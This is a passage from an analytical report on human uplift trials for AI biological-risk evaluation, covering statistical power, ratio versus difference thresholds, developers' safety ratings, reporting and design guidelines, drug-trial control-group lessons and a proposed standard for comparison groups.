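If success requires knowing what to do and then doing it, the recoding roughly halves the probability of the first step and doubles that of the second. The overall success rate stays at 20% of those who requested materials, but more of the failures are attributed to not knowing what to do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The researchers expect trials of newer models to find more uplift.

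That is a reasonable prediction, but 41% is a best case. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory, in which case those who chose wrongly would have done worse even with correct advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether this was so. If a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the controls. A trial would need about 150 people in each group to detect even that gap reliably, twice as many as Active Site had.

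The recoding also concerns only one task, so it doesn't explain why the AI group gained so little on virus production, where success rates were just as low. It does weaken the argument that the trial measured a lasting barrier, because a new release can correct errors in a model's advice but not a lack of manual skill.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary published before the reanalysis, compared the trial with the computer-based one by Scale AI and SecureBio. It concluded that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology were falling faster than physical ones. It also noted that neither trial covers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. In that case, the novice's own success rate at the bench would be the wrong measure of danger.

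### Anthropic's ratio limits

Anthropic set its ratio limits of 2.8 (acceptable risk) and 5 (significant added risk) for its trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It ran a similar planning trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It chose the internet as the control because it is the most accessible alternative to a model.

According to *Claude 4*, an online primer that summarises the system card, the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a spread of ±13 points. The ratio of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it "sufficiently close" to matter.

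The 38-point gap is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 8 to 10 people per group. The comparison with the limit is much less certain. If the spreads are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. The ratio would have reached the limit of 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, which would have happened if one of nine controls had scored 23 points lower.

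Anthropic did not treat the result as a pass. It released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it had not determined that the model had done so. The ratio limit thus worked more as a test of whether Anthropic could still rule out danger than as a line between safe and dangerous models. With groups this small, a ratio near the limit could not rule out danger.

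### Ratio or difference as a decision rule

A limit on the ratio may be impossible to cross. Nobody can score more than 100%, so the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the control group's score.

| Control score | Score with the model at a ratio of 2.8 | Points added at a ratio of 2.8 | Score with the model at a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9 | 25% |
| 10% | 28% | 18 | 50% |
| 25% | 70% | 45 | Impossible (125%) |
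| 40% | Impossible (112%) | n/a | Impossible (200%) |

The controls in Anthropic's trials scored between 24% and 27%. Even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been about 4, so no model could have reached the limit of 5. A control group with good tools, careful members or some contamination would make even a ratio of 2.8 impossible. Anthropic also set a limit of 80% on the average score of the people with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which a model could have exceeded without reaching a ratio of 5.

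Ratios also depend on how the graders award points. Suppose Deloitte's rubric had been worth 100 points and the graders had added 25 more for basic facts that everyone gets right. The scores of 25% and 63% would become 40% and 70%, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.8, although the plans had not changed. The difference would also fall, from 38 percentage points to 30, but proportionally less than the ratio.

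The case for ratios is that a trial's absolute scores mean little outside it. A control group score of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of novices with an internet connection could acquire a biological weapon. If the real chance of success without AI is one in a thousand, a ratio of 2.53 would raise it to about 2.5 in a thousand, which is a meaningful claim about risk. Adding the trial's difference of 38 percentage points would instead raise it to about 38%, which is wholly implausible. If b is the real chance without AI and r is the ratio, the model adds b(r − 1) to each attempt's chance of success.

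This calculation assumes that a ratio from a written exercise carries over to a real attempt. In the two-part task, it does if the model helps only with working out what to do, because the chance of carrying out the plan is then the same with and without the model and cancels from the ratio. But the model may help less, or more, with the practical part. Novices with AI were about 3.6 times as accurate as those without it in the computer-based trial, while the best estimate of the ratio from Active Site's laboratory is about 1.4. The participants, models and tasks differed, so these numbers don't measure how much the ratio shrinks in the laboratory, but they are a reason not to assume it stays the same.

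The calculation also needs b, which no trial measures. Without an estimate of b, a developer cannot tell whether a ratio of 2.8 adds a negligible risk or a serious one. Expected harm depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the real difference in success rates, and the ratio only helps to estimate that difference.

A rule can combine the measures. Amazon's, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, requires a gain to be both statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, so a small but certain gain is not enough. Adding a minimum difference to a ratio limit would similarly prevent alarms over a rise from one success to three. Neither rule helps when a trial is too small to detect a dangerous gain, because an undetected gain fails the significance condition. The upper end of the confidence interval is therefore more informative for a safety decision than the p-value. In Anthropic's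 trial, the estimated ratio was under the limit, but the upper end of its interval, on the assumptions above, was well over it.

### What METR learned from the trial

METR published five lessons from the Active Site trial, written by a researcher who helped run it. The most practical one is about timing. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial took eight weeks to run, and a team of four had worked on it for more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial.

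METR suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, rather than for every release, to check whether quick benchmarks still predict what people can do with AI. Between trials, the benchmarks would be used to assess individual models. The developer must be able to tighten safeguards after a release if the next trial shows they are too weak, so this approach would not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

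The other lessons are:

- **Staff are scarcer than money.** The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. What the field lacks is people who can organise a trial well.
- **Other threats need harder trials.** The study asked whether novices could do laboratory work with AI. A trial of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons would need participants who are harder to recruit and a measure of success for work that nobody has done before.
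- **Trials can mislead too.** They may underestimate what a model could do for skilled users. METR notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models find mistakes.
- **Safeguards should come first.** They take months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to show danger will start too late.

METR also values the control group's result in its own right. Experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI, and the trial provided a measured figure to compare later results with. METR says that if a future trial found an uplift of 15 percentage points, people would better understand what it meant for policy.

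Low success rates are a problem for the proposal to run two trials a year. METR says that most of the cost is fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. But comparing two models would take a group for each, and with a control success rate of 6.6%, a trial needs about 320 people per group to detect a doubling. Easier tasks, partial credit or longer trials would reduce that number, but they would measure something further from the whole sequence.

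### Whether trials still decide the safety rating

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. It omitted the GPT-4 trial that OpenAI had published in 2024. Amazon and Reflection have since reported trials.

Anthropic's trial was only one of many tests, and its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also compares the models with human baselines on several others. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the threshold was the experts' average score of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded it, so the test could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

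Another test used 33 questions about biological weapons that Deloitte had already given to novices, people with relevant degrees and experts with doctorates. Anthropic would have been concerned if a model had matched or beaten the experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than its two predecessors, though Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable. The card treats the model working alone as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice". This is probably cautious, since novices often do worse with a model than the model does alone.

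Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, still lists uplift trials as a source of evidence, along with automated tests, expert red teaming (specialists trying to draw out dangerous behaviour) and assessments by outside organisations. But it says Anthropic may skip "high-effort" work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the result would probably not change the assessment.

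Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 crosses its threshold for known weapons. It noted that the model is broadly more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it already treated as having crossed, and gave Opus 5 the same status and protections. It decided that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold for novel weapons, citing automated tests and evidence that an existing model, Claude Mythos 5, is stronger in this area. The Opus 5 card's sections on chemical and biological testing cover only automated evaluations, and neither decision depended on a new control group.

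OpenAI's High ratings of GPT-5 and GPT-Rosalind-6 follow the same pattern. The first was a precaution, and the second was based partly on a test without participants. Another Anthropic system card still lists a virology uplift trial for ASL-4, the level above Opus 4's. But for known weapons, developers now mostly assume that their best models could help, and they apply safeguards without measuring how much the models help.

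This is sensible as long as the safeguards stay in place. If a company already applies the strict protections, a trial that finds uplift doesn't change its safeguards, and Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that a model's exact position then matters less. The drawback is that nobody learns how much harm the safeguards prevent. Anthropic calls the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons low but not negligible, and measuring uplift would help outsiders judge that claim.

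A trial would become decisive again if a developer wanted to relax its safeguards, because the developer would need evidence that the model adds little, and a non-significant result from a small trial would not provide it. Suppose the control group's success rate is 6.6%, as in Active Site's laboratory, and the model makes no difference. A trial would need about 220 people in each group, nearly three times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of ruling out even a doubling of the success rate with a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

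## What existing guidance says about comparison groups

In the trials described so far, each research team decided for itself whom to recruit, what to pay them and what the control group could use. Researchers and government bodies have published guidance on such studies, but most of it covers how to report these choices rather than how to make them. For example, a reporting rule might require a developer to state what it paid its experts, while a design rule would set the rate or require a bonus for good work. A developer can comply with a reporting rule and still have a poor comparison group.

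### Reporting a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 voluntary criteria for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Three of them cover human baselines. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

| Criterion | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications, and for experts their field and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and anything about recruitment that could bias the sample |
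| Scores | Summary statistics, such as the mean | A measure of uncertainty, a reason for the choice of statistics, and any differences from the test the model took |
| Test conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | How the developer motivated participants, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems during testing |

Recruitment and pay appear only in the last column, so a developer can leave out both and still earn half a point on each criterion. It might also earn the full point for test conditions without mentioning pay, because the full point requires only "all or most" of the extra information.

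Suppose one developer gives five doctoral students ten minutes per question and a flat fee of $20, and reports every detail. The first developer earns full marks for its baseline. A second developer recruits 30 leading virologists and gives them two days and generous bonuses, but forgets to state the time limit. The second developer earns nothing for test conditions, although its baseline is much better.

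STREAM deliberately covers only the quality of reporting, so a report can comply even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. It refers readers to the checklist by Wei and colleagues for advice on running a baseline, but it does warn that poor test conditions can make a baseline artificially low.

All the information has to be in the developer's own report. If a benchmark's original paper describes the experts in detail but the developer gives only their average score, the developer gets no credit for participant description. Several developers compare their models with virologists' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, and each would have to describe those virologists in its own report.

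A developer with no human baseline must explain why, for example by citing cost or legal limits, or by pointing out that weaker models already beat experts. It must also offer another way to interpret the score, such as thresholds chosen by a panel of experts. A developer whose model is not among the most capable can use a stronger model's score. STREAM warns that comparing models with each other can have a "ratcheting" effect, the stepwise problem described earlier.

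The standard gives pay rates only in an invented example of good reporting. In it, fifteen experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, plus a bonus of $50, $100 or $200 for scoring above 60%, 70% or 80%. An expert who works all eight hours earns $1,600 before any bonus, so the top bonus adds only an eighth. The example shows how to disclose a pay scheme, but copying the scheme would give experts a fairly weak reason to try harder.

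### Participants, controls and pay in uplift studies

An appendix to STREAM offers provisional notes on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who had run them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper, covers such trials in much more detail. Its 33 guidelines have no legal force, and the paper describes them as a structured starting point. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

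Both texts mostly require disclosure about participants. The STREAM notes recommend that researchers state what they meant by "novice", how they recruited participants, and the participants' age, education and experience. The notes also describe the drawbacks of convenient recruits. People with security clearances may know more about the field than many attackers, and colleagues may help each other during the study.

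The 33 guidelines go further and recommend that researchers define the population by both field expertise and AI literacy, justify that choice, and report how closely participants match that population. Before assigning participants to groups, researchers should measure their AI literacy, motivation and performance on a sample task. In studies with fewer than 500 people, they should also balance the groups within each skill level. These recommendations concern study design, since they affect who ends up in each group, but they don't specify whether a study of biological risk should recruit first-year students or biology graduates.

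The guidelines require researchers to choose and justify a control condition, which may be no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice. They don't rank these options, so a developer could justify an internet-only control for one model and a rival-model control for the next, and comply both times.

The rules on compliance are more specific. Researchers should track what participants actually use and define compliance in numbers, for example as using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to. As a check, researchers should also estimate the effect among people who followed their instructions. In the simplest case, this is the dilution correction described earlier.

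The two texts differ on training. Most of STREAM's interviewees thought that a trial meant to find a model's maximum effect should use people familiar with AI or trained in it. The 33 guidelines warn against combining AI access with extra training, because the result would mix their effects. The STREAM notes suggest training both groups. They add that training only the treatment group could also teach it some chemistry or biology, which would inflate the uplift. Training both groups avoids this but may make the controls more tempted to use AI.

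Pay receives the least attention. The STREAM notes say that researchers should try to use pay to make participants about as motivated as a determined attacker, perhaps through an hourly rate suited to their skill and bonuses for reaching milestones. The notes don't suggest amounts. None of the 33 guidelines covers pay. The closest ones tell researchers to log effort, such as active and idle time, and to consider, for ethical reasons, offering the control group access to the AI after the study.

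### A sentence that has to name the control group

The 33 guidelines come with a template for stating a result. A well-supported claim should fit into one sentence that names the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size with its confidence interval, the outcome, the counterfactual and the study period. The sentence ends with a note that anything beyond a stated scope needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond what the study supports.

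Active Site's main result fits the template. Over eight weeks, assigning novices to the leading models of mid-2025 rather than to the internet alone changed the share who finished three core laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9). The novices had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Applying the result to skilled users or newer models would require more evidence.

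The template allows a short label for the counterfactual, which can hide differences that affect uplift. "The internet alone", for example, describes the control group in both Active Site's trial and the one by Scale AI and SecureBio, but Active Site also banned participants from posting questions on forums. The practitioners RAND interviewed proposed agreeing on standard sets of control resources, which would give such labels a fixed meaning.

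### Scores for people, the model and both together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a more prescriptive design. They argue that safety research should measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, and that a study needs at least three conditions:

- People, alone or in groups, do the task with web search, documentation and other common tools, but without AI.
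- The AI system does the same task by itself.
- People do the task with the AI system, through the interface they would have in real use.

This guidance defines the control group more firmly than the other texts do, because it doesn't allow controls to use a rival chatbot. But it doesn't set a date, and the resources "typically available to them" change every year. It also doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets in the AI-only condition.

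Vaccaro and colleagues use two ratios to summarise the three scores:

U = HAI ÷ H

S = HAI ÷ max(H, AI)

H is people's score alone, AI is the model's score alone, and HAI is the score of people using the model. U is the uplift ratio, and S is the synergy ratio, which is above 1 only if people and the model do better together than either does alone.

The Scale AI and SecureBio trial shows what S adds to U. On the pathogen test, U is 4.0 but S is only 1.0, because novices with AI did no better than the models alone. On the test of molecular biology methods, novices with AI did much worse than the models alone, so S is at most about 0.5. Without the AI-only condition, researchers could not have seen that better users might gain much more.

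If no one in the control group succeeds, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model lets people do something they could not do before, and recommend the highest level of scrutiny. The flag could easily be a false alarm in a small study. If one person in ten could succeed without AI, a control group of nine would have no successes about 39% of the time. The flag is much more convincing when the control group is large, or when other evidence shows that unaided novices always fail.

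Because human trials are slow, Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting U for a new model from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. Researchers would then run new trials only as spot checks and for models with a worrying forecast. The forecasts would depend on the control groups in the earlier trials. If some controls had a plain search engine and others had one with AI summaries, the formula would partly reflect the change in search engines.

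### How strong the evidence should be

The texts differ most on statistics. Under the 33 guidelines, a new claim about AI's effects needs a p-value below 0.005, a tenth of the usual limit. The reasons given are that early studies set precedents in a new field and that researchers can analyse the same data in many ways. Direct replications and large preregistered trials (more than 1,000 people in each group) may use a looser limit. METR's first trial with programmers would miss the 0.005 limit, since its confidence interval (2% to 39% slower with AI) implies a p-value of about 0.03.

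Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety researchers should worry more about missing a real danger than about a false alarm. They keep the usual significance threshold of 0.05 but want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. They would also relax corrections for multiple tests, such as the one in OpenAI's 2024 trial, and have researchers report both the corrected and uncorrected p-values.

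Both rules make trials larger. The table shows how many people a study needs to detect a rise in success from 10% to 20%. The guidelines don't set a fixed chance of detection, so the second row uses the usual 80%.

| Rule | Limit on the p-value | Chance of detecting the rise | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 0.05 | 80% | About 200 |
| 33 guidelines | 0.005 | 80% | About 330 |
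| Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.05 | 95% | About 325 |
| Both rules together | 0.005 | 95% | About 500 |

The designs in the two middle rows need almost the same number of people, but one reduces the chance of missing a real effect and the other reduces the chance of a false positive. With 325 people in each group, a study would miss a real doubling one time in 20 at the 0.05 significance threshold and about one time in five at the 0.005 threshold.

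The stricter limit makes sense for a claim that a product speeds up office work, where a false positive could mislead thousands of buyers. It suits a biosecurity trial poorly, because results for a dangerous model would more often fall short of the limit, and a developer could present that as reassurance. The guidelines partly guard against this by advising researchers to treat p-values as a scale of evidence, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong". Both texts also recommend equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within a range set in advance. A developer would need such a test to claim that a model is safe.

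The requirement of a 95% chance of detection is less strict when the effect to be detected is larger. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect of concern. If 10% of controls succeed, about 28 people in each group would be enough to detect a fivefold rise to 50%. A trial of that size would miss a doubling to 20% about four times in five. A developer could therefore meet the requirement and still learn very little about moderate uplift.

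### The EU code and other official texts

The EU's code has the closest link to binding law. The European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) connects the code's testing duties to Articles 55(1) and 56(5) of the EU's AI Act. These duties apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models whose effects could spread widely.

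The code is voluntary. Developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the same overview.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) uses "high scientific and technical rigour" as its quality standard for testing models. A developer may demonstrate part of this through "large enough sample sizes", statistical power, control of confounding variables and blind grading. These are examples rather than requirements because the list begins with "e.g.", not "including", which in the code's glossary introduces a minimum that developers must cover. The glossary gives no number for "large enough", so a developer with nine people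 in each group could try to argue that its trial qualifies.

The standard also covers whether results apply outside the test. Here too, a developer may show this by disclosing how the test differs from the real world. For an uplift trial, the developer could explain that paid volunteers probably give up sooner than an attacker would, or that the control group could not ask anyone for help.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists human uplift studies among the methods that signatories commit to using, alongside benchmarks and red teaming. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must also draw out a model's abilities with methods that match "the capabilities of potential misuse actors". If this applies to uplift trials, a developer concerned about skilled attackers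 could not rely on a treatment group made up only of people who barely know how to use a chatbot. But the summary's examples of such methods, including extra computing time and better prompts, concern the model rather than the people using it.

The code gives regulators more information than it gives the public. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release and provide them on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the rules. They must also record why they chose a particular method. The AI Office could therefore ask why a control group had no access to AI, or how much its members earned. Public summaries, where required, need only describe the results of the risk assessment at a "high level", and developers may remove sensitive commercial information.

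*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the AI Safety Institute at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments until 15 March 2025. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) that still called the guide a draft and described it as active as of August 2025.

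The NIST draft applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces", which it calls marginal risk. Measuring additional risk requires a baseline, and that definition alone doesn't specify whether the baseline includes other AI models. The draft notes that attackers may already have tools that serve them better than an AI model. It also says that organisations may be unable to imitate an attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge, and that realistic tests may be too dangerous or unethical.

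Official bodies and researchers also differ on what counts as an uplift study. According to the 33 guidelines, the UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 account of its methods describes such studies as assessing how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, while RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. METR's trials with programmers would fit RAND's definition but not the Institute's, so which trials a rule for "uplift studies" covers could depend on whose definition it uses.

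STREAM cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, among its sources for the view that expert-level performance often marks the threshold for high competence in a model. This view supports comparing models with experts, but it doesn't specify which experts to recruit or how to test them.

### Which choices the texts settle

The table compares the texts written by researchers because they deal most directly with studies of people. "Fixed" means that a text prescribes the choice. "Disclose" means that a team may choose freely but should report what it did.

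| Choice | STREAM, human baselines | STREAM, notes on uplift | 33 guidelines | Vaccaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Disclose number and qualifications | Disclose background and the meaning of "novice" | Disclose and justify | Specify familiarity with the model in advance |
| Resources without AI help | Disclose | Advice on limiting exposure to AI | Disclose and justify | Fixed: common tools, no AI |
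| Year of the control group's tools | Not mentioned | "2023 level" resources given as an example | Not mentioned | Not fixed: whatever is typical |
| Recruitment | Disclose, for a full point | Disclose | Disclose eligibility rules and numbers screened | Not in the design rules |
| Pay | Disclose, for a full point | Advice: hourly rate and bonuses | Not mentioned | Not in the design rules |
| Sample size | Disclose | Disclose what the study can detect | Fixed method: power analysis with a p-value limit of 0.005 | Fixed method: 95% chance of detection with a limit of 0.05 |

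## What a standard could fix, and what it would leave open

Drug companies have chosen their own comparison groups for decades, and regulators have had to work out which choices to trust. In July 2000, the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agree common rules for drug trials, issued *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*. The guideline describes five types of control, each with a rough counterpart in uplift studies.

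| Control in a drug trial | What the control patients get | Nearest counterpart in an uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | A dummy that looks like the drug | A chat window with no AI behind it |
| No treatment | Nothing, and everyone knows it | The internet without AI |
| Different dose | Less or more of the same drug | Less access to the model, or less training in using it |
| Active treatment | A drug already known to work | A rival model or a human tutor |
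| External | Whatever patients outside the trial got | Stored results from an earlier control group |

ICH explains what a trial with each of the five controls can and cannot demonstrate, without ranking them. Much of the guideline concerns assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a new drug and an old one perform equally well, both may work, or the trial may have been too poor to show that neither does. A company that wants to prove its drug is about as good as an established one must therefore set a margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall that would still count as "about as good", and show that the confidence interval excludes it.

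ICH also observes that a trial's purpose affects how carefully people run it. A company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo has a strong reason to avoid mistakes, because most mistakes hide a real difference. When the aim is to show that any difference is smaller than a given size, the same mistakes help, and ICH warns of "a much weaker stimulus" to prevent them. A developer that hopes to report low uplift is in this position, and the faults ICH lists apply readily to uplift studies.

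| Fault that hides a drug's effect | Equivalent in an uplift study |
|---|---|
| Patients don't take the drug | The treatment group barely uses the model |
| Patients respond poorly to this kind of drug | Participants can't act on the model's advice |
| Patients take other medicines | Controls use a chatbot |
| Patients would have recovered anyway | Participants would have succeeded without AI |
| Assessors know that everyone got an active drug and pass borderline cases | Graders know that every group had some AI and do the same |

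ICH's remedy is a trial with three groups, which receive the new drug, a placebo and a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo, the trial was capable of detecting an effect. To show that a drug does not cause some side effect, a company would ordinarily include another drug that does. An uplift study could likewise include a group with help that ought to work, such as a knowledgeable tutor. If the tutored group does no better than people with only the internet, a finding that the model adds little means almost nothing. None of the large biology trials described above had such a group.

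### Sponsors and their comparators

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined 42 reports of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with one another, 33 of them funded by drug companies. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials with the drugs' names and doses masked, and judged which drug came out ahead. They picked the sponsor's drug in 27. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid for them.

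Heres and colleagues then looked for design choices that might explain this. Several trials let patients take up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had pointed to an optimum of 4 to 8 mg, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that. Others capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose, 20 mg. Few reports said whether the trial had excluded patients who had already failed to respond to the comparator. One or two companies counted a drug as equivalent if it kept just over 60% of the rival's effect.

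Nobody has shown that these choices caused the pattern. Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative, describe most of the biases as subtle, and note that only repeating each trial without the suspect feature could show whether it affected the result. Companies may also start only the comparisons they expect to win, or publish only those they won. Independent funding did not guarantee quality. The company trials often had better methods, while the nine trials without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and some were too small to detect a difference.

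Later researchers could partly resolve the contradictions because the trials shared a symptom scale. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine better than both risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone better than quetiapine. This ranking is not circular, unlike the one in the 2006 title. Uplift studies have no common scale, so researchers can't pool them this way.

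### Where the analogy fails

A drug company wants its product to win every efficacy trial, but an AI developer's incentives depend on whether it is selling a model or assessing its risks, as they do with human baselines. Readers therefore need to know a study's purpose, not just its sponsor, to guess the direction of any bias. The same company could truthfully tell customers that its model doubles the output of staff who have no AI, and tell a regulator that the model adds little for people who already have a rival's. A standard could require a developer that advertises gains over people without AI to include a control group without AI in its risk assessment.

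Drug regulators can also refuse to approve a product after a badly controlled trial, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own results against their own thresholds.

ICH considers a placebo generally inappropriate when an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. A control group without AI seldom raises this ethical problem, because volunteers lose very little by going without AI for a few weeks.

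### A specification, item by item

A standard can prescribe a value for a design choice, offer a menu of options, or require only that researchers disclose what they chose. The table shows what each approach would mean for seven choices in a study of biological risk. It is a sketch, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Choice | Prescribed value | Permitted menu | Disclosure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
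| Participants | Fixed bands, each with a floor and a ceiling | The developer picks a band | The developer describes whoever took part |
| Reference arms | No AI, today's public AI, and a human tutor | Any one of the three | The developer names its control |
| Resources | One dated list for all trials | A choice of lists from different years | The developer publishes its own list |
| Recruitment | One national panel | At least two approved routes | Numbers invited, screened and enrolled |
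| Pay | A formula for wages and bonuses | Wages, with or without a bonus | The amounts paid |
| Dropouts | One method of counting them | Any recognised method, named in advance | How many quit each group, and when |
| Decision rule | One rule and one margin | One rule, with a margin the developer picks | The developer's own rule |

Disclosing a study design choice is enough when readers can recalculate the result under a different choice. For example, if they know how many participants dropped out, they can recalculate it with the dropouts included. But if the control group used a rival's chatbot, readers can't work out how the group would have done without it, however much is disclosed. Letting developers choose from a list of methods is safe only if the methods lead to similar verdicts, because otherwise a developer can choose the one that suits it.

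**Participants.** The choice of participants can change a study's conclusion, so a standard should set fixed bands of expertise. One band might run from a single relevant college course to an unfinished degree, roughly as in Amazon's study. The next might cover people with a bachelor's degree in the field, and the last people with a doctorate and laboratory experience. In the invented two-part task, beginners gained 6 percentage points, students 20 and experts 4.5, so a developer free to pick one band could report an uplift of 4.5 points instead of 20. The standard could require the first two bands in every study, and the third when a threshold concerns experts. Each band needs a full-sized sample, which makes this the most expensive item on the list.

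A standard that required one control group without AI and another with today's public models would stop a developer from reporting only the smaller uplift. A group taught by tutors is needed only to support a claim of low uplift, since finding a large difference already shows that the trial could detect one. But the result can't be known beforehand, so a developer that wants the option of claiming low uplift would have to include the tutored group from the start.

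The standard would publish a dated list of permitted resources for each reference arm. The list for the arm without AI would name search engines with AI summaries switched off, databases, textbooks and video sites, and state whether participants may ask other people for help. The list for the reference arm with AI would name models and versions. If the standard offered lists from several years, a developer could choose the one that gives the strongest control.

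A standard should probably offer a menu of recruitment routes, because no single route works in every country and no national panel exists. A sensible rule would require at least two routes, exclude the developer's own staff, and require separate results for each route so that readers can see whether they differ.

**Pay.** A standard could set pay at the local wage for someone with the band's qualifications, plus a bonus for each completed stage, on the same schedule for every group. Unlike a fixed sum, this would adjust for inflation and for wage differences between cities. The bonuses might add up to half the wages. That share would be arbitrary, since nobody has tested which one best imitates a motivated attacker, but it would be the same in every study.

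Requiring studies to disclose how they handle dropouts would nearly be enough, but prescribing a method adds no burden and prevents a team from choosing one after seeing the data. Counting dropouts as failures can hide uplift if more people quit from the treatment group. A claim of low uplift should therefore hold whether analysts count dropouts as failures or exclude them.

**Decision rule.** ICH's margin translates directly. Let M be the largest uplift, in percentage points over the arm without AI, that a regulator would accept. The possible outcomes are:

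- If the whole 95% confidence interval lies below M, the trial has shown low uplift.
- If the whole interval lies above M, the model is over the limit.
- If the interval includes M, the result is undetermined, and the developer applies the same safeguards as if the model were over the limit.

The last rule would encourage larger trials, because an inconclusive result from a small trial would no longer count as reassurance. Suppose that 25% of controls succeed, that M is 15 points and that the model adds nothing. A trial with 130 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of showing low uplift, while one with 40 in each group would have about a one in three chance.

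There is no scientific answer to how large the margin M should be. ICH describes the choice of a drug margin as partly a matter of clinical judgement, and the margin for a dangerous capability depends on how much added risk a society will accept. A public body should set it, since a developer would have an interest in a lenient one.

### The specification applied to one study

Suppose a developer tests a new model on students who have taken one biology course. It assigns 50 to the model and 50 to a control group that may use the web and any public chatbot. In the model group, 5 quit and 27 succeed. In the control group, 10 quit and 20 succeed. The developer leaves out those who quit and gets success rates of 60% and 50%. The 10-point gap has a confidence interval from −11 to +31, and the developer reports no significant uplift.

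Suppose an independent team tests the same model under the specification, with 200 students in each of four groups. The team sets M at 15 points and counts students who quit as failures.

| Group | Succeeded | Gain over the web without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web without AI | 50 of 200 (25%) | n/a | n/a |
| Web and public AI models | 80 of 200 (40%) | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
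| Web and the new model | 108 of 200 (54%) | 29 points | 20 to 38 |
| Web and a human tutor | 110 of 200 (55%) | 30 points | 21 to 39 |

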